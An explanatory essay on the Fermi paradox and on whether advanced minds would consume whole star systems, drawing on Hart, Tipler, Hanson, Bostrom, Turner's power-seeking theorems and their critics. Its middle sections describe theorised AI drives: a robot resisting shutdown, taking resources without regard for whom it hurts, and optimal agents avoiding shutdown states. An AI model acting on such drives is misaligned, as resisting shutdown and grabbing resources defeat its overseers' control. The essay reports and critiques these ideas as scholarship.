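# Would Advanced Minds Consume Whole Star Systems? Resource Acquisition and the Fermi Paradox

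## What is the argument from the empty sky?

The Fermi paradox is that other civilisations could have arisen in many places over a long time, yet we have found no sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions in 1950 where everybody was. Astronomers, economists and philosophers have since proposed answers ranging from the claim that life almost never gets started to the claim that other civilisations are hiding.

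One version of the Fermi paradox starts from theories of intelligence which predict that a sufficiently capable mind, biological or artificial, would keep acquiring matter and energy until it had consumed its own star system, then move on to others. If such minds arise often, one of them should have reached the Solar System long ago. But Jupiter is intact, and nothing blocks the Sun. Astronomers can also explain other stars and galaxies well as dead matter obeying physical law, without any engineering.

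### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced minds are unbounded consumers: for them, more matter and energy is always worth the cost of getting it, however much they already have.
2. They can convert whole star systems to their own use, and they can cross the distances between stars.
3. Converting and crossing take little time compared with the age of the galaxy.
4. Many such minds have arisen within reach of us.
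5. We would notice the result.

If all five hold, we should notice something. We notice nothing. So at least one premise is false.

The argument is valid but rather modest, since it leaves open which premise to reject. People often give the same name to a shorter, worse argument, that extraterrestrials cannot exist because nobody has observed them. Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, correctly called that a "formally invalid inference". Spelling out the premises fixes the logic, but it does not answer his other objection, that the observational record is too thin to support the claim of absence. That objection now counts against premise 5.

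The more confident someone is that all five premises are true, the more an empty sky should surprise them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance, so an empty sky should not surprise them much.

Most replies deny one of the premises. Those who think that advanced minds become content, or restrain one another, deny premise 1, that their appetite is unbounded. Others deny premise 2 because they suspect that nobody can take planets apart or survive the trip between stars. Against premise 3, William Newman and Carl Sagan argued that settlement would spread far more slowly than the settlers' ships travel, because colonies may limit their own growth or die out. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II* recounts their comparison to Rome, which can be crossed on foot in a day but took much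 longer to build.

People reject premise 4 for different reasons. Some think intelligent life is so rare that we are the first, at least in this galaxy. Others think civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread. Still others accept that expanders (civilisations or machines that keep taking new star systems and do not stop by choice) are common in the universe at large, but argue that nobody could evolve where expanders have already arrived. Observers would then always find themselves in a region that expanders had not reached. Those who think that advanced minds hide, or that their works look natural to us, reject premise 5 instead.

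### The numbers

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, is roughly 100,000 light-years across and is around 10 billion years old. More than half of its history had passed before the Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about a million years to cross the galaxy, which is one ten-thousandth of the galaxy's age. The observable universe, which includes many other galaxies, has something like a billion trillion stars.

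Earth also seems to have formed later than most Earth-like planets. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (Ćirković, 2016) draws on a 2001 calculation by Charles Lineweaver that put the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way at 6.4 ± 0.9 billion years. A typical Earth-like planet would therefore have a head start of almost two billion years on ours, enough time to cross the galaxy nearly two thousand times at a tenth of light speed. The head start matters only if life elsewhere develops on roughly the same schedule as life here, and nobody knows whether it does, because Earth is our only example.

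### From Fermi's lunch to Tipler's machines

Fermi never published anything on the subject. The best evidence of what he said is *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985), which draws on letters from the three people at lunch with him: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. On the walk to lunch at Los Alamos, some of the group had been talking about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men stole the city's trash cans. Later, Fermi suddenly asked where everybody was. The others laughed because they all understood he meant extraterrestrials.

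In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that a highly developed civilisation would probably turn starlight into far-infrared radiation on a large scale, as a by-product of using energy. This idea is associated with the Dyson swarm, a large number of orbiting collectors that together catch much of a star's light. *Some Thoughts on Dyson Spheres* (2016) describes many independently orbiting colonies, built by a population that has run out of room, rather than the solid shell suggested by the more familiar name, "Dyson sphere". The energy a swarm collects must eventually leave as waste heat, which is low-temperature radiation, so a star behind a dense swarm would be faint in visible light and bright in the infrared. Dyson's paper gave astronomers a way to test the idea of rebuilding a planetary system for its energy, which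 Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* traces to science fiction of the 1930s.

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by their energy use. On the Kardashev scale, a Type I civilisation uses the energy available to a planet, a Type II civilisation that of a star, and a Type III civilisation that of a galaxy. The Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that went from using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to using all the Sun's light would multiply its energy supply about two billion times. Going from one star to a galaxy would multiply it again by 100 billion or more.

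The argument began with the astronomer Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). Hart started from the observation, which he labelled Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups and rejected each.

- Physical explanations make space travel infeasible, which denies premise 2.
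- Sociological explanations have the extraterrestrials choosing not to come, which in the present version denies premise 1.
- Temporal explanations say that they have not had time to get here. This can mean slow expansion (premise 3) or a late start (premise 4).
- The remaining family says that they came, though we do not observe them here today. That denies premise 5, or premise 1 if the visitors lost interest and left.

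After rejecting those, Hart saw only one explanation left: "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." He estimated that explorers could traverse most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, and he concluded that ours is probably its first civilisation and that an extensive search for radio messages would probably waste time and money. His extraterrestrials explore and settle the galaxy as humans explored and settled the Earth, and his argument doesn't require them to consume stars. The resource version needs a stronger premise 1, but it also has more support for premise 5, because a dismantled planet is harder to overlook than a settlement.

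In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler replaced Hart's colonists with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves. According to Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, the change was meant to avoid the cost of supporting humanoid travellers and their fragility. A probe reaches a star system, mines an asteroid or a moon, builds its copies and launches them towards further stars, where they repeat the process. The sender has to build only the first probe. If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation alone outnumbers 100 billion stars. Many people call such craft von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked out in theory how a machine could build any device, including itself, from raw materials and a program.

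Tipler popularised the self-reproducing probe but did not invent it. *More Recent Developments*, a history of self-reproducing machines, credits J. D. Bernal with the first proposal, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Freitas with the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete probe, in 1979–80. Tipler estimated that such probes could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years with the rockets of his day. He concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe.

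Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, attributes the argument to Hart, with an extension by Tipler. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, 27 years after Fermi's 1950 lunch and two years after Hart's paper. On Gray's reading, Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel but not the existence of extraterrestrials. Gray thinks attaching Fermi's name to the argument did harm. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1981, and Gray suspects that Fermi's authority has continued to discourage such funding.

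Gray is right about who first published the inference, but his account of Fermi's own views is shakier. It relies mainly on York's recollection that Fermi suggested interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. York told Jones that he was hazy about those remarks and that Jones should "probably discount them". York recalled more confidently that Fermi estimated the number of Earth-like planets and the chances of life and technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. Gray leaves this out, although it is most of the paradox, if York remembered it correctly. Teller did not think that much came of the conversation. Fermi seems to have noticed the tension but not drawn Hart's conclusion from it.

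Ćirković, replying to Gray, thinks that none of this bears on the problem. Astronomers study planetary nebulae even though the name is misleading and the nebulae have nothing to do with planets.

### The Great Filter

Hart and Tipler took the silence to mean that nobody else exists. The economist Robin Hanson asked what it implies about us. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps on the way from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly across the universe:

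1. the right star system
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. where we are now
9. a colonisation explosion

As far as anyone can see, nothing has completed every step on the list. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson uses the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so.

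The filter's position matters a good deal to a civilisation at step 8, such as ours. If the filter is early, say at the origin of life or of complex cells, our ancestors already got through it by luck, and the silence need not worry us. If it is late, it lies between us and step 9, and many civilisations have probably reached our stage while practically none went on to expand. Hanson concluded that evidence of life elsewhere is bad news, because if life arose independently on Mars, for example, the first few steps must be easy and the improbability must lie in later ones.

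Hanson's definition of a "late filter" covers more than extinction, which is what people often take the term to mean. A civilisation that survives for a billion years but permanently bans colonisation has also failed to reach step 9. Anyone who answers the paradox by denying premise 1 or premise 2 is therefore also proposing a late filter, though it may be a painless one.

The filter also has to be very big. Hanson estimated that evolution on Earth passed roughly nine hard steps, stages expected to take far longer than a planet stays habitable. He added one step for getting the right planet around the right star and one for humanity surviving its present stage. He calculated that these eleven steps would be enough if each let through an average of one candidate in a hundred. Only one candidate in 10<sup>22</sup> would then pass all eleven, and there are about 10<sup>21</sup> stars.

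The longest delays in the fossil record don't reveal which evolutionary steps were hardest, because the time a hard step took on Earth is almost no evidence of how hard it was. Hanson illustrated this with locks. Suppose you have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost never finish. In the rare runs where you do, the ten-hour lock and the hundred-hour lock each take about 0.24 hours on average, because any run in which one of them took much longer failed. The same selection applies to evolution, since everyone who can ask about it descends from a successful run.

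Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the biological steps, on the grounds that we understand them least. He allowed ample room for disagreement and warned against assigning the improbability to whatever nobody understands yet.

### Unbounded or large, expanding or visible

Much of the dispute depends on two distinctions. One is between an unbounded appetite and a merely large one. A mind might want the entire energy output of its star, an enormous amount by human standards, and then be satisfied, leaving all the other stars in the galaxy alone. A correspondent in The New York Review of Books, defending the case against extraterrestrials, listed among the ways people try to escape it the suggestion that a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to do whatever it pleases with the resources of its own solar system. Whether a mind keeps expanding depends on the value of the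 next star compared with the effort of getting it. If extra resources are worth less and less to a mind as its holdings grow, at some point the next star is worth less than the resources needed to acquire it, and the mind stops. Premise 1 says that this point never comes, and showing that intelligent agents want a great deal is not enough to establish that.

The other distinction is between expanding and being visible. A civilisation that stays home inside a Dyson swarm visits nobody, but astronomers could detect its waste heat from far away. A civilisation could also park one small, quiet probe beside every star in the galaxy and go unnoticed. Hart's Fact A concerns arrivals on Earth. Ćirković prefers a broader datum, the Great Silence, which covers any detectable trace of other civilisations anywhere from which light has had time to reach us.

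The evidence for an empty sky is stronger for some kinds of activity than for others. Hanson pointed out that we would know by now if anyone had dismantled Jupiter or restructured most of the asteroid belt, but conceded that much smaller colonies could be hard to detect. The absence of radio signals is even weaker evidence. By Gray's count, surveys covering much of the sky had searched 0.3 gigahertz of the 1 to 10 gigahertz window, and most watched any given spot for only minutes.

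For an unbounded consumer, expanding is almost the same as becoming visible. Starlight that escapes into space is unused energy, and a mind that always found more energy worth the effort would want to collect it wherever it went, unless it had a stronger reason to hide. The step from "they expand" to "we would see them" is therefore easiest to defend for minds with the appetite that premise 1 describes.

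## Why would an advanced mind want ever more matter and energy?

Matter and energy are useful for almost anything, so an advanced mind with nearly any goal would have a reason to gather them, even if it were not greedy. This is the standard defence of premise 1. It applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (the things they want for their own sake) would pursue many of the same means. Most of the literature is about artificial intelligence, but the reasoning applies to any mind that chooses its actions to suit its goals.

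### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a ten-minute version of the paper, he works through the example of a robot that only wants to play chess.

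1. The robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. How it works inside does not matter.
2. Once it is capable enough, some of those actions change the robot itself. A better search algorithm would help in every future game, so the robot will want to improve itself.
3. A careless change could alter its goal and spoil every future game. The robot will therefore want to state its goal clearly, as a utility function (a numerical score for each outcome), and protect it.
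4. It will also want to remove inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit through such flaws behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.
5. A robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess, so it will resist.
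6. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost every goal, chess included. The robot will want more of them, and nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts in getting them.

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that because most resources are in space, rational agents would have a reason to explore it and to try to reach each region before anyone else.

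Omohundro's argument shows that an advanced mind would want more resources, but not how much more. A robot that wants to win as many games as possible could always use another computer, and eventually another star. A robot that wants to win one tournament would also have Omohundro's drive to acquire resources, but it would run out of uses for extra hardware fairly soon.

Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pointed out that removing every inconsistency takes effort, and that an agent who doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs. But resource acquisition doesn't really depend on that step, because an agent with slightly inconsistent preferences can still see that fuel is useful.

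### Bostrom and the price of a star

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a mind is places almost no restriction on what its final goal could be. A superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) might therefore care only about calculating the digits of pi. We can't assume that it would outgrow material acquisition just because we associate wisdom with simple tastes. The thesis also allows for brilliant minds with very modest goals, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want a galaxy. To argue that it would, Bostrom needs a second thesis, his version of instrumental convergence, according to which certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

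Bostrom lists resources among the means that would serve many different goals. He thinks a superintelligence would want them even with no neighbours to impress, although people often accumulate wealth for social reasons, such as status, friends and mates. He expects it to want more than the computing power needed to run its mind and a pleasant virtual world, partly because mature technology would make raw matter and energy useful for so much. A mind could use them to think faster, keep running for longer, create new lives, store backups or build defences. He expects such projects to use up far more than one planet.

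Bostrom's other reason is that acquiring more resources gets easier. With self-replicating probes, a mind has to build only the first one, so it could acquire a large part of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there, with roughly the effort of acquiring its first star. Even slightly useful resources would then be worth having. He expects a sphere of infrastructure to grow at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe carries the remaining galaxies out of reach.

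The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an artificial mind whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would dismantle planets because their metal can be made into paperclips, even if it had no hostility towards them. After the last planet in its own system, it would have the same reason to dismantle those in the next. Turner and colleagues, whose theorems are discussed below, recall the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example of a machine with a more serious goal, which turns the Earth into computers to prove a famous mathematical conjecture.

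The paperclip maximiser is an easy case, however, because its final goal has no limit. It needs instrumental reasoning only to work out where to find the material. Bostrom's argument is harder to make for minds whose goals look finite, and he offers two examples.

Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. He argues that it would still harvest the rest of the cosmos, to build computers that work out better uses for the planet's resources and to surround the planet with ever stronger defences. He accepts that the benefits would diminish steeply, but thinks the process might go on indefinitely because acquiring more resources would also keep getting easier.

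The other is a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, but it can't be completely certain that it has made 32 and that they all meet the specification. So it keeps checking, and gathers resources for more checks. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility will continue as long as no other action offers more.

Bostrom says this holds if acquiring the resources has no relevant cost to the agent. That condition is demanding, because even the faintest preference for saving energy or doing something else would eventually outweigh the value of another recount. The planet's guardian is more plausible, since worrying about rivals is more reasonable than worrying about miscounting to 32. But its case also depends on costs falling at least as fast as benefits, and Bostrom estimates neither.

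Bostrom argues that even an impatient mind, if it finds its early probe launches worthwhile, will find later ones worthwhile too. Suppose it discounts the future at a steady rate, so that a star it will get in 100 million years is worth almost nothing to it today. The resources it would spend on launching the probe to that star are just as far in the future, so the same discount shrinks the value of both, apart from a constant factor.

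That is correct, but the constant factor can stop a mind from starting. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light takes 40 years to cover four light-years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a star 40 years away is worth about 2 per cent of one available now, before allowing for the time it takes to put the star to use. So Bostrom's reply works for fairly patient minds.

Bostrom also says the conclusion applies most clearly to a singleton, a single decision-making agency that can prevent any rival from arising within its domain. He adds that expansion might not be worthwhile without probes that take few resources to build, and that a late starter might find that others had taken everything within reach. A mind unsure whether powerful rivals exist would face strategic problems that he says we don't fully understand. Any expander would probably have that uncertainty, since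 it would see an empty sky much like ours and face the same Fermi paradox.

### When the goal grows with the resources

Bostrom had already described a different argument for premise 1 in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, values an additional happy life just as much however many already exist. If every star can support the same number of lives, the hundred-billionth star is worth as much to such a mind as the first, so this argument doesn't depend on his later one about falling costs.

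Bostrom's calculation assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once. Since a human lifetime lasts two or three billion seconds, he estimated that about 10<sup>14</sup> (a hundred trillion) potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. The number is far larger if the people are simulated on computers. He assumed that a star could power 10<sup>42</sup> computer operations a second and that a human mind needs 10<sup>17</sup>. The supercluster could then run 10<sup>38</sup> minds at once, and each second of delay would lose about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives.

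Much of this is guesswork about engineering, but the figures would still be enormous if they were a billion times smaller. The moral assumptions matter more. Bostrom's utilitarian has to count a life that never begins as a loss, and to value each additional life equally, however many there already are. Many philosophers reject one or the other. Someone who thinks that people who never exist have lost nothing could feel no urgency about the same unused starlight.

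Despite the title, Bostrom argued that avoiding extinction matters more than expanding quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a small share of them, while extinction would waste them all. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A delay of 10 million years makes little difference to the Fermi paradox, because it is only about a thousandth of the age of the galaxy. Utilitarians who waited that long before setting out could still have arrived here long ago.

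For both a paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian, value rises in proportion to the matter and energy available, though their aims have nothing else in common. Premise 1 follows almost immediately for such minds, provided that the next star yields more resources than it takes to acquire. Nobody knows how many advanced minds would have values like these. The power-seeking theorems are meant to avoid that problem by proving something about goals in general.

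### What Turner and colleagues proved

The best-known of these theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). They apply to Markov decision processes, a simple model of an agent making choices. The model has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent has some actions that lead, perhaps with some randomness, to other states. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the greatest total reward, where a reward at each future step counts for a fraction γ of what it would have counted one step earlier.

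Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a probability distribution D over reward functions R, they write:

POWER<sub>D</sub>(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E<sub>R∼D</sub>[V<sup>∗</sup><sub>R</sub>(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V<sup>∗</sup><sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s if its reward function is R, and E<sub>R∼D</sub> is the average over the reward functions in D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and the agent becomes more patient.

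Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. At a dead end the agent gets the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

They then need a way to talk about "most" reward functions when there are infinitely many. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. An action a tends to be optimal compared with an action a′ if, whichever reward function they start from, a comes out ahead in at least as many shuffles as a′. In symbols:

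P<sub>D</sub>(s, a, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> P<sub>D</sub>(s, a′, γ)

where P<sub>D</sub>(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is an optimal choice at s.

Turner and colleagues' result on keeping options open has two main conditions. The futures available after a must contain a copy of the futures available after a′, meaning the same pattern of possibilities with different states in it. The agent must also be able to reach those futures only by choosing a or a′ now. Under these conditions, they prove that the inequality above holds for every γ. The idea behind the proof is to take any reward function that makes a′ strictly better and swap the rewards between each future of a′ and its copy. The new reward function makes a strictly better, so the count of reward functions favoring a′ can't exceed the count favoring a.

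They prove a related result, under a less strict symmetry condition, for perfectly patient agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to steer towards larger sets of lasting outcomes. Since shutdown is usually a single outcome with no way out, they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

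None of these theorems is about matter or energy. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources. The proofs also assume an optimal agent and a world with finitely many states. Counting shuffles is a guide to a real agent's likely behavior only if the shuffles are about equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones.

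The more powerful position is also not always the best one to aim for. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with a probability of 1/3, and the second with a probability of 2/3.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares comes closer to the question about stars. Thorstad (2024) sets it out in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The universe consists of separate regions, and the agent moves resources between them to maximise its total utility. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns what the agent invested there and sometimes more. Suppose what happens in a region r can change the agent's utility by at most c, and U is the most utility it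 can achieve without drawing new resources from r. If adding a cheap lunch in r would bring its total above U + c, then every optimal strategy takes resources from r.

A lifeless star system is a clear example of a region where c is close to zero. But the theorem assumes that the extra resources will raise the agent's utility somewhere. If the agent already has all it wants, they won't, and only a weaker theorem applies, under which taking the resources would be no worse than leaving them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that indifference won't protect a star system from a mind that wants more resources, but they don't show that advanced minds will keep wanting more.

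### The critics

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence by asking what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds that rational choice favours some kinds of action, which Thorstad reports as keeping options open, keeping one's current desires and leaving less to chance. Resource acquisition is not on the list, and Gallow thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent's choices will promote it.

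In a one-off choice, random desires are as likely to favour leaving an asteroid alone as mining it, so they give no overall push towards mining. The natural reply is that resources help an agent get what it wants later. If mining the asteroid gives the agent more choices afterwards, then the bias towards keeping options open that Gallow identifies should favour mining. This is a good reply, but it works only if gathering resources usually leaves an agent with more options, and no action in Gallow's models clearly corresponds to gathering resources. It also doesn't establish how large the bias is.

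Thorstad objects mainly to an inference in Bostrom's definition, from the claim that resources would help agents achieve their goals to the claim that agents will pursue resources. He replies that agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that even agents who do pursue money or power may want only a moderate amount, such as the monthly salary he hopes to receive, rather than enough to rule the world.

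Thorstad is writing about whether AI systems would disempower humanity, and only part of his objection applies equally well to the Fermi paradox. Scruples about harming others explain why someone would not rob a bank, but they are a weaker reason to leave an uninhabited star alone. His point about degree applies fully. Premise 1 requires a mind to want every star it can profitably reach, so it is not enough to show that the mind would want some.

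Thorstad also objects to counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state in one of Turner and colleagues' examples with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and never leaving. Either sophisticated agents would see that all this sheep-counting is much the same, so we can't predict much about their behaviour by counting states, or we could keep them harmless by offering them Dreamland.

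Dreamland would have to run on a physical system, and a system with more matter and energy can be in more distinct states. A mind that wanted the largest possible Dreamland would therefore have a reason to collect stars. But it might not want the largest, because most of the additional states might seem to it like more of the same. We would have to know something about its goals to rule that out.

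The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* He agrees that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The first mind to leave its star system in an empty galaxy might well be such an agent, so this exception could matter more for the Fermi paradox than it does on Earth.

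### From some more to no limit

The random rewards used earlier show that "more is useful" and "no amount is enough" can be very different claims. Suppose that an agent can settle into any of 100 lasting outcomes, with rewards drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1. On average, the best of them is worth 100/101, or about 0.990. Now give the agent access to 100 more. Half the time, the best outcome is among the new ones, so if access is free, doubling the number has an even chance of helping, however many times it has already been doubled.

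The gain is tiny, though. The best of 200 outcomes is worth 200/201 on average, or about 0.995, so the second hundred add only half a per cent of the full range. If gaining access to them lowered the agent's result by 0.01, it would be worthwhile in fewer than one case in five. Even a small fixed loss is therefore enough to make an agent that usually benefits from more options usually decline them. The next doubling would add about half as much, a quarter of a per cent.

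Patience can reverse this again. Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. If it has to give up resources only once and the better outcome lasts for ever, the loss doesn't affect that average. Bostrom's home-planet guardian is in a similar position, since it uses resources once on a probe and benefits for as long as it exists. The argument for unlimited acquisition is strongest for such a mind, as long as its new territory takes few resources to run and never endangers it.

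Premise 1 therefore requires that resources be useful and that advanced minds either have goals that grow with what they own, or be so patient, and need so few resources to launch a probe, that a small gain always justifies the launch. A mind with ordinary impatience, whose goal could be almost completely satisfied with a few stars, would take only those few.

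## What could make an advanced mind stop taking more?

The mathematical form of a mind's values determines when taking another star stops being worth the effort. This can happen after a dozen stars or never.

### Diminishing returns

Let R be the matter and energy a mind controls, and R<sub>0</sub> the amount in one star system. A mind with linear values has the utility function u = R/R<sub>0</sub>, so every system is worth as much to it as the one before. A mind with bounded values might instead have

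u = 1 − exp(−R/R<sub>0</sub>)

which rises towards 1 but never gets there. With one system, this mind already has 63 per cent of the most it could ever have. With ten, it falls short of the maximum by about 5 parts in 100,000, and with a hundred by about 4 parts in 10<sup>44</sup>.

Suppose each mind has ten systems and can gamble them for all 100 billion in the Milky Way. The linear mind would accept any chance of winning better than one in 10 billion, but the bounded mind would refuse if its chance of losing were more than about 5 in 100,000. If the bounded mind had a hundred systems, it would refuse even a 4-in-10<sup>44</sup> chance of disaster, which is a smaller risk than any project carries.

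Even the bounded mind gains a little by taking another system if doing so uses only matter and energy and returns more than it uses. To stop the mind, expansion must have a downside that more resources can't make up for, such as a risk of ruin, a moral objection or a preference for doing something else. Let k be the size of that downside per system, on a scale where the early systems are worth about 1 each. The mind stops when the value of one more system falls to k.

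| Value of R systems | Stops at, if k is one in a million | Stops at, if k is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| R (linear) | never | never |
| 2√R (square root) | 10<sup>12</sup> systems | 10<sup>24</sup> systems |
| ln R (logarithmic) | 10<sup>6</sup> systems | 10<sup>12</sup> systems |
| 1 − exp(−R) (bounded) | 14 systems | 28 systems |

When expansion requires a millionth as much effort, the bounded mind takes only 14 more systems. The square-root mind takes the whole galaxy in both columns, even though each star is worth less to it than the last. Diminishing returns therefore stop a mind from taking more only if they diminish fast.

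In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) calls returns "diminishing" only if they grow more slowly than every root of R (the square root, the cube root, the hundredth root and so on), as logarithms do. He cites research finding that people's well-being rises with the logarithm of their income, and that many wealthy nations have passed the point where using more resources adds much to it. He suggests that advanced societies may therefore have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies.

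The evidence Vallstrom cites supports logarithmic utility, though, which has no ceiling. In the table, the logarithmic mind still takes the galaxy if expansion uses few enough resources. The evidence is also about individuals. Doubling a rich person's income does little for them, but a civilisation can use the same resources to support more people, each of whom benefits greatly from the first resources they receive. That is how Bostrom's total utilitarian avoids diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would restrain a civilisation that cares how well its members live, but not one that also wants as many members as possible.

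Vallstrom also expects old, rich societies to become more cooperative, because someone with more than enough loses little by sharing. A hunter who brings home more meat than he can eat may as well feed his neighbour, who may return the favour when the hunter catches nothing. This could explain why an advanced mind would leave an inhabited planet alone, but it is a weaker reason to leave a lifeless star system alone, since there is nobody there to share with.

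An advanced mind might stop taking more because it has nothing left to learn. *Permanence*, a paper on evolutionary answers to the Fermi paradox, recounts this idea from a 1987 short story by the Russian author Vladimir Khlumov, which the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov later developed. If a finite amount of information describes the world completely, a mind could process all of it and have no problems left to solve, and intelligence would then come to an end. But a world with a finite description could still raise endless questions, just as mathematicians can derive endless theorems from a short list of axioms. A paperclip maximiser would also keep gathering matter after it had learned everything, because it uses the matter to make paperclips.

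### Making sure

Bostrom's reply to anyone who relies on finite goals is the machine that never stops checking whether it has made exactly 32 paperclips.

Vallstrom gives a formula for a similar case. If n independent attempts each secure an outcome with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If each recount has a nine-in-ten chance of catching a given mistake, the chance of having missed it is one in a million after six recounts and one in 10<sup>44</sup> after 44. The certainty gained from each further recount therefore shrinks as steeply as the gains under the bounded utility function.

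A pure maximiser would still take a gain of one part in 10<sup>44</sup> if it had to give up nothing in return. But recounts don't help at all when they share a flaw. A machine with the wrong definition of "paperclip" will repeat the error in every recount, however many stars it uses to power them.

A designer could avoid this problem by penalizing effort. If each recount subtracts a millionth of the goal's value, the machine above stops after six recounts. A deadline could also work. A machine whose goal depends only on how many paperclips exist on Friday has no use for a star four light-years away, because nothing it sends there could arrive in time.

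A machine told to stop once it is 99.9 per cent sure it has met its goal may do so, but it could instead turn the galaxy into paperclip inspectors, because that plan would also leave it at least 99.9 per cent sure. The designer also has to tell it to choose, among the plans that reach the threshold, the one that uses the fewest resources.

Evolution has already produced minds that stop checking. Most people check once or twice that they have locked the front door, then leave because they have other things to do. A civilisation of such people, or of machines with a similar mixture of aims, would not take a second star's resources just to recheck how many paperclips it had made.

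It might take one for protection, as Bostrom's home-planet guardian would. But its own colonies could become a danger to it.

### Colonies that become rivals

A mind that sends a question to a colony four light-years away must wait at least eight years for an answer. For a colony on the far side of the galaxy, the wait could be nearly 200,000 years. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a human would experience eight years as eight million. Nobody can supervise a colony with such long delays, so the colonists must make their own decisions, and over time their goals may diverge from those of the mind that sent them.

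*The Fermi Paradox* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, suggests that a rational civilisation might prefer to keep its backups close to home. Distant colonies might turn hostile, experiment recklessly with new technology or develop values that eventually lead to conflict. These dangers would arrive late, and the home civilisation couldn't control them.

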